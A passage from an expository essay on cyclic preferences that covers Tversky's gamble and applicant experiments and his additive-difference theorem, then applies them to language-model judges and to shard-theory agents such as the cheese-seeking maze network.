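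The numbers fit that reading quite well. If a student is indifferent among three crimes and tosses a coin for each pair, a cycle on the first test has a one-in-eight chance of recurring in the same direction on the retest. So even if nobody had cyclic preferences, some of Rose's cycles should have survived the retest. But Rose asked about only one criterion, seriousness, and did not arrange the crimes so that different aspects of seriousness conflicted. His result is therefore weak evidence about people who face options like May's.

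### Did the ban on ties create the cycles?

Gordon Tullock and others blamed May's result on the missing tie option. The psychiatrist J. M. Davis, who repeated May's experiment in 1958, also concluded that students were choosing partly at random between partners they liked equally. Random choices don't explain why all 17 cycles ran the same way, but a ban on ties could, if students who found all three candidates equally attractive picked the one in each pair who was better on more criteria. Those students would cycle in May's direction every time without strictly preferring anyone.

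Making B slightly richer, but still poorer than A, could distinguish this student from one who decides by counting criteria. A student who had found A and B equally attractive should now prefer B, while one who only counts criteria should still choose A, because A is still ahead on two of the three.

Later researchers repeated forced choices to see which cycles last, though with gambles instead of marriage partners. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed 11 sets of three gambles, most of which would produce a cycle in anyone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize. One set had these gambles, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds:

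- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. This is a majority vote over the possible combinations of prizes, and it ignores the size of each win.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick made each choice twice, and each was paid for one randomly drawn question. Excluding one control set, their choices formed cycles about 26% of the time, and cycles against the direction that vote counting predicts outnumbered those in the predicted direction by roughly 19 to 7. With the three gambles above, 59 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z the first time, and 26 of them did so again. If those 59 had chosen at random the second time, only about seven would have repeated the cycle. No student repeated the cycle that vote counting predicts.

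In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) used how often people gave different answers to the same question to estimate how often they make mistakes. After allowing for these mistakes, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, all running opposite to the direction the vote would produce, and rejected majority rule as a description of how people choose between gambles. In a follow-up, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most of the 22 participants were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Some people's cycles therefore persist when choices are repeated, although counting wins and ignoring their size cannot explain those that ran the opposite way.

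## Tversky's gambles: ignoring small differences

A majority vote counts a small difference as much as a large one. An agent could instead ignore small differences and choose by the large ones. Tversky gave the example of an employer comparing three job applicants on two dimensions, with scores in multiples of some amount ε (epsilon):

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
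| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores aren't perfectly reliable. If two applicants' intelligence scores differ by more than ε, the employer picks the applicant with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one.

Applicants x and y differ by exactly ε in intelligence, which is too little to count, so x wins on experience. Applicants y and z also differ by ε, so y wins on experience. But x and z differ by 2ε, so z wins on intelligence. The employer prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

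This is the threshold rule, which Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder. It can produce a strict cycle with only two drives, whereas a vote needs at least three. The differences in intelligence around the loop are −ε, −ε and 2ε. They add up to zero as usual, but the rule ignores the two small losses and counts only the gain. The differences in experience are 2ε, 2ε and −4ε, and the rule counts the two gains but ignores the loss.

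With three options, two drives can produce a cycle this way only if they rank the options in exactly opposite orders. No two of the foraging animal's drives do, so no two of them can produce a cycle under the threshold rule. All three together can. Suppose that differences of 5 or less don't count:

| Comparison | Food | Safety | Novelty | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A by 5 | **B by 7** | A by 3 | B |
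| B and C | B by 4 | B by 3 | **C by 6** | C |
| C and A | **A by 9** | C by 4 | C by 3 | A |

In each pair, only one drive has a difference large enough to count, and it is a different drive each time. So the animal prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, no matter which drive it consults first. When the drives voted, the same nine values produced the opposite cycle.

Whether a cycle appears depends on the size of the threshold. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) describes five gambles in which the chance of winning rises from 50% to 66% in steps of 4 percentage points, while the prize falls from $100 to $84. Someone who counts a 4-point difference ranks the gambles by their chances, while someone who ignores even a 16-point difference ranks them by their prizes. Any threshold in between produces a cycle. An agent that uses the threshold rule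 can therefore look consistent if the options are too close together or too far apart to produce a cycle.

### Strict priority has no cycles

These cycles come from the threshold rather than the order of priority. In a strict lexicographic order, any difference on the first drive decides, however small, and the agent consults the next drive only to break an exact tie. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, compare this to alphabetizing words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

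Suppose an agent with a strict order of priority among its drives prefers A to B and B to C. On the first drive where the three options aren't all equal, A must score at least as high as B, because otherwise the agent would prefer B to A. B must score at least as high as C for the same reason. Since the three scores aren't all equal, A scores higher than C, so the agent prefers A to C. This proof fails for the threshold rule because several differences that are each too small to count can add up to one that counts. In the employer's case, the differences between x and y and between y and z are too small to count, but the difference between x and z is not.

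A strict order of priority can even be written as a weighted sum. The foraging animal's values are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so with weights of 100 for food, 10 for safety and 1 for novelty, any difference in food outweighs any differences in safety and novelty combined. The totals are 1,014 for A, 581 for B and 157 for C.

Suppose an agent ranks options by food first and uses safety only to break ties. If the amounts of food and safety can be any real numbers, no weighted sum or other real-valued utility function can represent its preferences, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. If one could, then for each amount of food, an option with safety 1 would score higher than one with safety 0, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different amounts of food couldn't overlap, because an option with more food always scores higher. Each gap would contain a fraction,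 so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer. The agent's preferences still have no cycles, because the proof of transitivity didn't use a utility function.

### Five gambles

In his first experiment, Tversky used five gambles designed to produce cycles in people who ignore small differences in probability. Each paid the stated amount or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average payout |
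|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made payoffs easier to compare than chances. Tversky expected some people to take the higher payoff when two gambles were next to each other in the list, and the better chance when they were far apart.

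Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. To qualify for the main experiment, a student had to prefer the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighboring pairs, but prefer e to a. Eight qualified. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times in all between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

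Six of the eight participants violated transitivity, always in the predicted direction. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained that the difference between neighboring gambles was small, so he took the higher payoff, but the difference between a and e was big, so he took the better chance. When the experimenter asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

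Tversky reported that the violation was significant at the .05 level for five of the eight. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his test, and when they corrected it, only one violation was significant. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues applied a more accurate test and found three. Regenwetter and colleagues have argued that most of the data could come from people who switch between several consistent rankings.

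### College applicants

The second experiment used hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants with more intellectual ability scored lower on the other two. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would matter most, that the other traits had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. In giving these instructions, he came close to recommending the threshold rule.

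Of 36 students, 15 passed a screening like the first one. From each student's choices, Tversky estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability had to be to affect the choice. He then gave each student five new applicants, spaced so that neighbors differed by less than this threshold and the most distant ones by more. In one set, neighbors were 3 points apart on intellectual ability, 6 on emotional stability and 10 on social facility.

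About two weeks later, the students chose between the applicants in each pair three times. They picked the less intellectually able of two neighboring applicants 78% of the time, but picked the least able applicant over the most able in only 2 of 45 choices. Their choices were intransitive in 30.7% of all the sets of three applicants. Tversky estimated that people with transitive preferences would produce 19.9% by chance, while the threshold rule predicted 30.2%.

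None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few asked to see the record. One student first blamed a mistake, but after hearing the threshold rule explained, he or she called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices". Tversky mostly agreed, because such rules save effort and usually give good approximations. He thought people also used them outside the laboratory, and gave the example of a customer who is about to buy a basic car for $2,089. The customer adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and other options, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the customer now prefers the basic car to the one with all the options.

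### What the screening means

Because Tversky screened his participants, his success rates are a poor guide to how common such cycles are. Six of the eight participants in the main experiment violated transitivity, but he had selected those eight from a group of 18 and never tested the other ten in that experiment. He said he was asking whether reliable cycles could be produced, and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. The screening doesn't undermine the results for the people who passed it, since the main experiments used fresh choices.

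Tversky also gave a single session to 36 unscreened students, and 13 of them met the screening criterion. Only 6 met it when he doubled the steps in probability, and only 8 when he made the steps in payoff smaller. The result therefore depends on how the gambles are spaced as well as on which people are chosen.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez tried the original gambles on much larger unscreened groups, partly to test the priority heuristic, a version of the threshold rule. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig had proposed this heuristic in 2006 as a general account of how people choose between gambles. Someone using it ignores probability differences of less than 10 percentage points, so it predicts that most people will have cyclic preferences among Tversky's gambles.

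In a group of 417 students, the majority took the better chance of winning in all ten pairs. Each pair came up twice. Only five students repeated the predicted cycle among a, c and e, and another five repeated the opposite cycle. With prizes 100 times as large, one student out of 327 repeated each cycle. Between 7% and 10% of each group met Tversky's screening criterion, compared with about a third in several earlier studies.

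These students had seen the chances as numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 6% of people had truly cyclic preferences when the chances were shown only as pie charts, as Tversky had shown them, and less than 2% when the charts also gave percentages. They suspect that some people see two similar slices as equal and then apply a transitive rule to what they see. A gamble's perceived chance of winning would then depend on the gamble next to it, so the proof for scoring rules wouldn't apply.

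### Threshold or gradual change

If people who have cycles do use a threshold, their choices should switch abruptly once the difference in probability is large enough. Ranyard and colleagues compared this prediction with a simpler version of another of Tversky's models, in which people weigh the difference in payoff against the difference in probability. In their version, the preference for the higher payoff weakens by a fixed amount with each step between two gambles. For Tversky's first participant, the strength of this preference was 2.52 − 0.98d, where d is the number of steps, and the logistic curve turns it into a probability. The two models fit that participant's choices like this:

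| Steps between gambles | Chose higher payoff | Gradual model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

Both models produce cycles, because both predict a choice of the higher payoff when gambles are two steps apart and the better chance when they are four steps apart. This matches the participant, who preferred a to c, c to e, and e to a. But the participant's choices changed gradually, and the threshold model does not reproduce this.

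Ranyard and colleagues analyzed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. A model that produces cycles was the best supported for 41 of them. The evidence favored the gradual model for 31 of these 41, the threshold model for 4, and neither clearly for the other 6. The 116 include 26 people whom Tversky and Montgomery (who ran one of the replications) had screened out and whose data were unavailable.

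The cycles were also fairly predictable. In four of the studies, a separate set of choices suggested that 29 participants would violate transitivity, and a model with cycles had strong support for 20 of them. It had strong support for only 5 of the 31 tested participants whose separate choices had not suggested a violation. People without cycles may not have been balancing payoff against probability, since Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, found that many transitive patterns matched a rule that uses only one dimension, such as always taking the better chance of winning.

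### Tests that don't need cycles

An agent may use a threshold rule without showing a cycle, so a lack of cycles can't rule out such a rule. In *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, Birnbaum (2010) derived other predictions that hold for every order of priority and every threshold.

A rule that ignores small differences never adds them up, so two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice can't reverse it together. In one test, 91% of people chose a safe gamble over a risky one. More than 80% still chose the safe gamble when the risky one had either a better prize or a better chance of winning, but 65% chose the risky one when it had both.

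A threshold rule also predicts that anything the two gambles share, such as the probability of the higher prize, will not affect the choice. Birnbaum offered a choice between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. When that chance was 1%, 83% of people took the safer gamble, but when it was 99%, only 17% did.

Birnbaum and Bahra looked for individual exceptions. They gave 136 students three sets of gambles that used some of the same prizes and probabilities, so a threshold estimated from one set predicted choices in another. In 333 cases, one pattern of choices was clearly the most common, and only seven of those patterns were cyclic. Only one student had cycles in two sets that a single threshold rule could explain, but that student's choices changed with the shared probability, which no threshold rule allows.

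The effect of shared probability also counts against any model that only adds up separate differences in prizes and probabilities, because a probability that both gambles share adds nothing to the total. The effect fits models that give each gamble one score by multiplying each prize by some function of its probability, and those models never produce cycles. Ranyard and colleagues don't claim that their gradual model works beyond Tversky's gambles.

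## Adding up differences between options: when cycles return

The gradual model that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to the gambles is a simple case of a broader model that Tversky proposed alongside the threshold rule. In this broader model, the chooser takes the difference between two options on each drive, adjusts it, and adds up the results. Without the adjustment, this would be a weighted sum, so any cycles must come from the adjustment.

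### The additive difference model

In the additive difference model, each drive i gives option x a value uᵢ(x). A difference function φᵢ (phi) then turns the gap between two options on that drive into an advantage or a disadvantage. The chooser prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

and is indifferent if the sum is zero. Each φ must be increasing, so that a bigger lead always counts for more, and continuous, so that it has no jumps. It must also be odd, which means that φ(−δ) = −φ(δ) for any difference δ. A lead of 5 then helps the leading option exactly as much as it hurts the other one.

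Suppose the foraging animal takes the square root of each difference, keeps its sign, and adds the results. A leads B by 5 on food and 3 on novelty but trails by 7 on safety, so A's margin over B is 2.24 + 1.73 − 2.65 = 1.32. B's margin over C is 1.28, and C's margin over A is 0.73. All three are positive, so the animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Squaring the differences, again keeping the signs, gives margins of −15, −11 and −56. The animal now prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is the opposite cycle. The reason can be seen in the food differences, which are 5, 4 and −9 around the loop. Square roots shrink the 9 more than the 5 and the 4, so the signed roots add up to 1.24. Squares enlarge the 9 more, so the signed squares add up to −40. The other two drives also have two smaller differences in one direction and a large one in the other, so they contribute to the same cycles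 as food.

Tversky noted that most earlier explanations of cycles, including the threshold rule, assumed that the chooser ignores some of the information in each choice. Here the animal uses every difference on every drive, and an advantage on one drive can always make up for a disadvantage on another.

Cycles can arise if the animal takes square roots after subtracting one place's numbers from another's, but not if it takes them before. An animal that benefits less from each extra unit of food might value each place by the square roots of its numbers. The totals would then be 6.16 for A, 6.06 for B and 5.88 for C, and no cycle is possible because each place has a single score. The values uᵢ in the model can therefore be curved like this without producing cycles.

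### Which functions are safe

Tversky proved exactly when the model's preferences are transitive. The answer depends on the number of drives, not counting any drive that gives every option the same value:

- With three or more drives, preferences are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, meaning that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive number tᵢ.
- With two drives, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t. The two functions must be the same apart from a change of unit.
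- With one drive, they are always transitive.

A linear difference function multiplies each difference by a fixed number, and adding the results gives a weighted sum with weights t₁, t₂ and so on. So with three or more drives, addition with fixed weights is the only rule in this family that never produces a cycle.

The condition for two drives also allows curved functions, but the curve doesn't affect the choices. If the functions match, x beats y when φ₂(tδ₁) is greater than φ₂(−δ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are x's leads on the two drives. Since φ₂ is increasing, this happens exactly when tδ₁ is greater than −δ₂, so the choice again depends on whether a weighted sum, tδ₁ + δ₂, is positive. When two drives conflict, the larger weighted advantage wins, and applying the same increasing function to both advantages doesn't change which is larger. With a third drive, two modest advantages can combine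 against one large one, and the result then depends on the curve.

### Why the function has to be a straight line

The proof uses loops of ties. If x ties with y and y ties with z, transitivity requires x to tie with z. On each drive, the difference between x and z is the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. So if two sets of differences each produce a tie, adding them drive by drive must also produce a tie.

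With two drives, suppose a lead of a on the first exactly balances a lead of b on the second. Repeating the same step n times shows that na must balance nb. Tversky shows that a/n must also balance b/n, so any fraction of a balances the same fraction of b, and continuity extends this to all the numbers in between. The two functions are therefore the same apart from the unit, with t = b/a.

With three drives, some pairs of options differ on only two of them, so the result for two drives applies to each pair of drives. After a change of units, all three drives share one function φ. The last step can be shorter than the one in Tversky's appendix:

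1. Let x lead y by a on the first drive, trail by a on the second, and equal y on the third. They tie, because φ(a) − φ(a) = 0.
2. Let y lead z by b on the first drive, equal z on the second, and trail by b on the third. They tie too.
3. Then x leads z by a + b on the first drive, and trails by a on the second and by b on the third. Transitivity requires a tie here as well, so φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

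Setting b equal to a gives φ(2a) = 2φ(a), and the same argument works for every other multiple and fraction. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero.

This proof rules out broken chains of ties. A curved function also produces strict cycles if slightly better options are available. With square roots, suppose x = (9, 0, 0), y = (5, 4, 0) and z = (0, 4, 5). Then x ties with y and y ties with z, but z beats x because √4 + √5 is more than √9. If x's first value rises to 11 and y's to 6, x beats y, y beats z, and z still beats x.

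### Capping the differences

A cap is an even simpler adjustment. Any difference larger than c, in either direction, counts as c, and smaller differences count in full. With a cap of 3, A's lead over B on food counts as 3 instead of 5, and its deficit on safety counts as 3 instead of 7. Its lead on novelty is already 3, so its margin is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3. Other caps give these results:

| Cap (c) | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Result |
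|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | cycle |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | cycle |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | cycle |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | C and A tie |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 9 or more | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | A, B, C |

All nine differences are between 3 and 9 in size. A cap of 3 therefore turns each one into 3 or −3, and the margins are three times those in a majority vote. A cap of 9 changes none of them, so the animal is back to choosing by a weighted sum. As the cap rises from 3, the cycle lasts until the cap reaches 7.

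At exactly 7, C and A tie, and a forced choice between them can still complete the cycle. With a weighted sum, a cycle would require all three options to tie.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a cap, because it requires the function to keep increasing and a capped function is flat beyond c. *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) calls the version that allows flat stretches the "weak additive difference model". The cycle would remain even without the flat stretch. If each point beyond 3 counted as 0.01 of a point, the margins would still be positive, at 2.98, 2.98 and 2.95.

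A cap also leaves each drive consistent on its own, since the food drive still favors the place with more food, however large the gap. A threshold doesn't, because it makes each drive indifferent between neighboring options but not between distant ones, as with the coffee drinker. The cap therefore shows more clearly that the combination rule alone can create a cycle.

In the row for a cap of 8, an observer would see choices that follow the ranking A, B, C, as they would under a weighted sum, but the margins add up to 1 instead of zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits margins like these into a linear part, which sums to zero around the loop, and a cyclic part. The margins are entirely cyclic with a cap of 3, but with a cap of 8 the cyclic part is only 1/3 on each link, and the linear part outweighs it on the link between C and A. The boundary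 is a cap of 7, where the two parts cancel on that link.

Repeated choices can sometimes reveal the cyclic part even when the majority choices form no cycle. Suppose the cap is 7.5 and the logistic curve turns margins into choice probabilities. A then beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 62% of the time. Under a weighted sum, A would beat C at least as often as it beats B. Tversky concluded from the theorem that, with three or more drives, a chooser in this family whose majority choices are transitive for all possible options must also meet this stricter condition. Such a chooser who fails it on three options therefore has cycles among some other options.

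### Votes and thresholds

The additive difference model becomes a majority vote if the difference function for each drive jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Tversky described the threshold rule as another limiting case of the model. Under that rule, the function for the most important drive stays at zero until the difference passes the threshold, then jumps to more than the other drives can contribute together. Continuous functions can approximate either jump as closely as one likes, but the jumps violate the theorem's continuity condition, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a vote or a threshold produces cycles.

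Some functions with jumps never produce cycles. For example, giving food four votes, safety two and novelty one amounts to a strict order of priority, which rules out cycles even though none of the difference functions is a straight line. If each function rose steeply through zero instead of jumping, cycles would be possible, but only among options with at least one difference small enough to fall on the slope.

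Rules that ignore small differences and add up the remaining comparisons follow a pattern close to the theorem's. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* reports Ng's result for independent drives. With one drive, such a rule can produce two ties and then a strict preference where transitivity would require a third tie. With two drives whose weighted thresholds are equal, it can produce two strict preferences and a tie. Strict cycles appear with three or more drives, or with two drives whose weighted thresholds differ, as they did for Tversky's employer.

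### Where the cycles are

The theorem guarantees that some of the possible options form a cycle, but an experimenter may never test those options. The animal with a cap of 8 ranks A, B and C consistently. If every place had twice as much food, safety and novelty, the same animal would have margins of 6, 6 and 6, and its choices would cycle. An animal with a cap of 3 would look consistent in a habitat where no two places differed by more than 3 in food, safety or novelty.

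In the gamble experiment, even a chooser whose preferences formed cycles was consistent on many sets of three gambles. The gradual model that Ranyard and colleagues fitted to Tversky's first participant produces a cycle in only five of the ten possible sets.

The proof requires a set of options rich enough to produce every difference it uses. *Transitivity in the small and in the large for states-additive SSB utilities* (1989) reaches the same conclusion for a related model of choice under uncertainty. Transitive preferences must be linear if the set of options is rich enough, but need not be if it is sparser. Tversky thought the cycles might be very difficult to find without knowing the form of the difference functions.

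With enough options, though, the result extends well beyond adding up differences. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a wider family of rules, in which each drive can assign any number to a pair of options, as long as swapping the options reverses the sign. For example, food could count for more when both places are nearly empty. According to their survey, Peter Fishburn showed that with at least three drives and suitable assumptions about the options, a chooser in this family with transitive preferences is back to adding up a separate value for each option. Rules such as scoring each place by its worst value don't contradict this, because they don't add up contributions from the drives.

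### Several objectives, one judge

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, then train the second model on the judgments. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when these judgments form cycles. It cites Tversky for the observation that "one of the most common root causes of intransitivity" is scalarization, which means collapsing several objectives into a single metric. If scalarization here included weighted sums, this claim would contradict the proof that a weighted sum never produces a cycle.

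The judge was Qwen3-14B, an open language model. For each of 100 prompts, it compared several answers from a smaller model, two at a time. Each prompt came with a checklist of things a good answer should do. In one condition, the judge read the whole checklist and gave an overall preference. In the other, it compared the two answers on one item at a time. Once there were enough answers to compare, the judge often had cyclic preferences in both conditions, but less often when it judged single items.

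This is some evidence that overall judgments add cycles of their own. But the single-item results are averages over items, and the experimenters didn't recombine the items into one verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining them. Single items also produced cycles, which may account for some of the cycles in the overall judgments. Accidental cycles also become more likely as the number of answers grows. If a judge chose between each pair of answers by coin toss, the chance of a cycle would rise from 25% with three answers to 88% with five.

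An overall judgment of a pair could produce cycles even if every item were consistent. The judge scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the first answer is much better, 2 means that the two are about equal, and 0 means that the second is much better. Its prompt includes the instruction "do not evaluate each response in isolation". Because the scale stops at 4, it caps the difference that a score can show. Suppose a judge used this scale to compare the foraging animal's three places, calling a lead of 3 "somewhat better" (a score of 3) and a lead of 4 or more "much better" (a score of 4). A against B would score 4 on food, 0 on safety and 3 on novelty, for a total of 7, where 6 would be a tie. B against C would also total 7, and so would C against A. The judge would have produced a cycle by combining three consistent objectives into one number for each pair. In this sense the remark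 about scalarization is right, and Tversky's theorem supports it.

But Zhang, Yu and colleagues also apply it to an earlier training method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). In RLCF, a judge scores each answer on each checklist item, and another language model supplies weights for combining the scores into one reward per answer. They write that this can lead to intransitivity, but it can't if each answer keeps its scores and the weights stay the same for all answers to a prompt, because each answer then has a single total. The rewards may be noisy or weight the checklist badly, but they still put the answers in order. *Back to Blackwell* relies on the same fact when it objects that standard training cannot represent cyclic preferences, because a reward model learns a single ordering of the answers.

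The benchmark results don't support the claim about RLCF either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose PROSPER, which trains the model on whichever checklist item it currently does worst on, instead of adding up the items with fixed weights. Their judge preferred PROSPER's answers to the RLCF model's about two-thirds of the time. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, PROSPER scored 55.4 and RLCF 41.4. But PROSPER also compares answers in pairs, while RLCF scores them one at a time. A version of PROSPER that used only the overall judgments, the kind with more cycles, scored 55.3 on the same test.

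## A shard agent whose weights depend on the situation

The foraging animal added up its drives using the same weights in all three comparisons. An agent made of shards might use different weights, because each shard is active only in certain situations. Whether its preferences can be cyclic depends on how its shards combine and what changes their influence.

### Bidding for plans

Writers on shard theory usually describe shards as "bidding" for plans. According to *broad picture of human values*, when you expect someone you like to be unhappy, a shard activates and bids for actions that would change this. When you choose a career, you compare several possible futures and pursue the one that wins a "popularity contest" among the shards.

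Several combination rules fit this description. Adding the bids for each plan gives the foraging animal's three places totals of 15, 14 and 13. If the highest single bid wins, A's 10 for food beats B's 8 for safety, which beats C's 7 for novelty. Both rules give each place one number, so neither can produce a cycle. A popularity contest sounds more like a vote. If each shard votes for its favorite of all three places, the places tie with one vote each. If the shards vote on two places at a time, the votes form the same cycle that May's students showed.

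### Doughnuts and mirrors

Garrett Baker tried to make the idea more precise in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, after complaining that there was "no way of attaching numbers" to shard theory's concepts, which made its explanations hard to refute. Baker's imaginary agent has one shard that likes doughnuts and another that likes being thin. Each has a certain amount of bidding power in each context:

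| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

(Baker's text gives the thinness shard slightly more power in an unremarkable room, but the table makes the two equal.)

Several contexts can apply at once, and Baker suggests either adding or multiplying their numbers. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, adding gives the doughnut shard 15 bids, while multiplying gives it 50. Baker suspects that a second doughnut in the same room should count for less than the first, but leaves this to experiment, along with whether shards can see each other's plans or make binding commitments.

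The model doesn't specify how bids become a choice. The simplest reading treats bidding power as a weight in a weighted sum. Suppose the agent is ordering dessert for later and can have a whole doughnut, half a doughnut or nothing. The doughnut shard values these at 5, 3 and 0, and the thinness shard at 0, 3 and 4. The agent's ranking then depends on the room it is in when it orders:

| In view | Weights (doughnut, thinness) | Whole | Half | Nothing | Ranking |
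|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 10, 1 | 50 | 33 | 4 | whole, half, nothing |
| Mirror | 1, 10 | 5 | 33 | 40 | nothing, half, whole |
| Doughnut here, doughnut next door, mirror (added) | 16, 12 | 80 | 84 | 48 | half, whole, nothing |
| Doughnut here, doughnut next door, mirror (multiplied) | 50, 10 | 250 | 180 | 40 | whole, half, nothing |

The last two rows describe the same room, so the choice between adding and multiplying can change what the agent orders. But each row is still a consistent ranking, because its weights are the same for all three desserts.

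Baker also said that a model like this would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's behavior, or if the only function that did was a list of the agent's move in every situation. Baker suggested testing such a model on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, with one shard for the cheese, another for the upper right corner, and distance from the cheese as the context.

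### The cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

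Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances (from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line) were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance improved predictions even after they accounted for path length, so whether the network goes to the cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

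The researchers also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time, and to their surprise the two changes didn't interfere with each other.

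This is good evidence that at least two separable influences within the network affect its choices, but weaker evidence that their weights change. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has "context-dependent" goals, but a fixed weight on cheese would also fit the distance results if the value of the cheese fell with distance. The experiment couldn't have shown a cycle, since each maze offered only two destinations.

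Later work has used similar mazes for other purposes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simplified version of the cheese task to look for training methods that prevent the mistake. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) come closer to testing for cycles. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents a second time, with another object as the goal. Afterwards, they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 random mazes per pair.

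Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require choices to be this consistent, because the agents had only learned to reach one goal at a time. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, so their choices came close to a single ranking even though they had learned two goals.

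To predict an agent's choices from its training history, Brown and Young also modeled each object's value as the sum of its features' values, so a red cross gets the value of red plus the value of a cross. In that model, an agent is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The fit isn't perfect, and they didn't count cycles, so the pairs that the scores got wrong could include some that belong to real cycles as well as near-ties. The random mazes averaged out the effects of distance that Mini and colleagues had found, so the result shows little about how the agents' priorities varied between mazes.

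### When changing weights produce a cycle

If the situation sets the weights, the proofs for weighted sums still apply to all choices made within any one situation. The foraging animal might weight its drives equally at noon but double the weight of safety at dusk, when predators are about. Its ranking is A, B, C at noon and B, C, A at dusk, with no cycle at either time.

An experimenter who pooled choices from noon and dusk could still record a cycle. Suppose the animal chooses between A and B and between B and C at noon, and between A and C at dusk. It picks A over B (15 to 14), B over C (14 to 13), and C over A (18 to 16). The recorded choices form a cycle, although the animal's preferences don't form one at any time of day. Someone who tested Baker's agent with a doughnut in view for two pairs of desserts and a mirror in view for the third would get the same result.

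A real cycle is possible if the weights depend on the pair being compared. The margin of x over y is then

w₁(x, y)[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + … + wₙ(x, y)[vₙ(x) − vₙ(y)],

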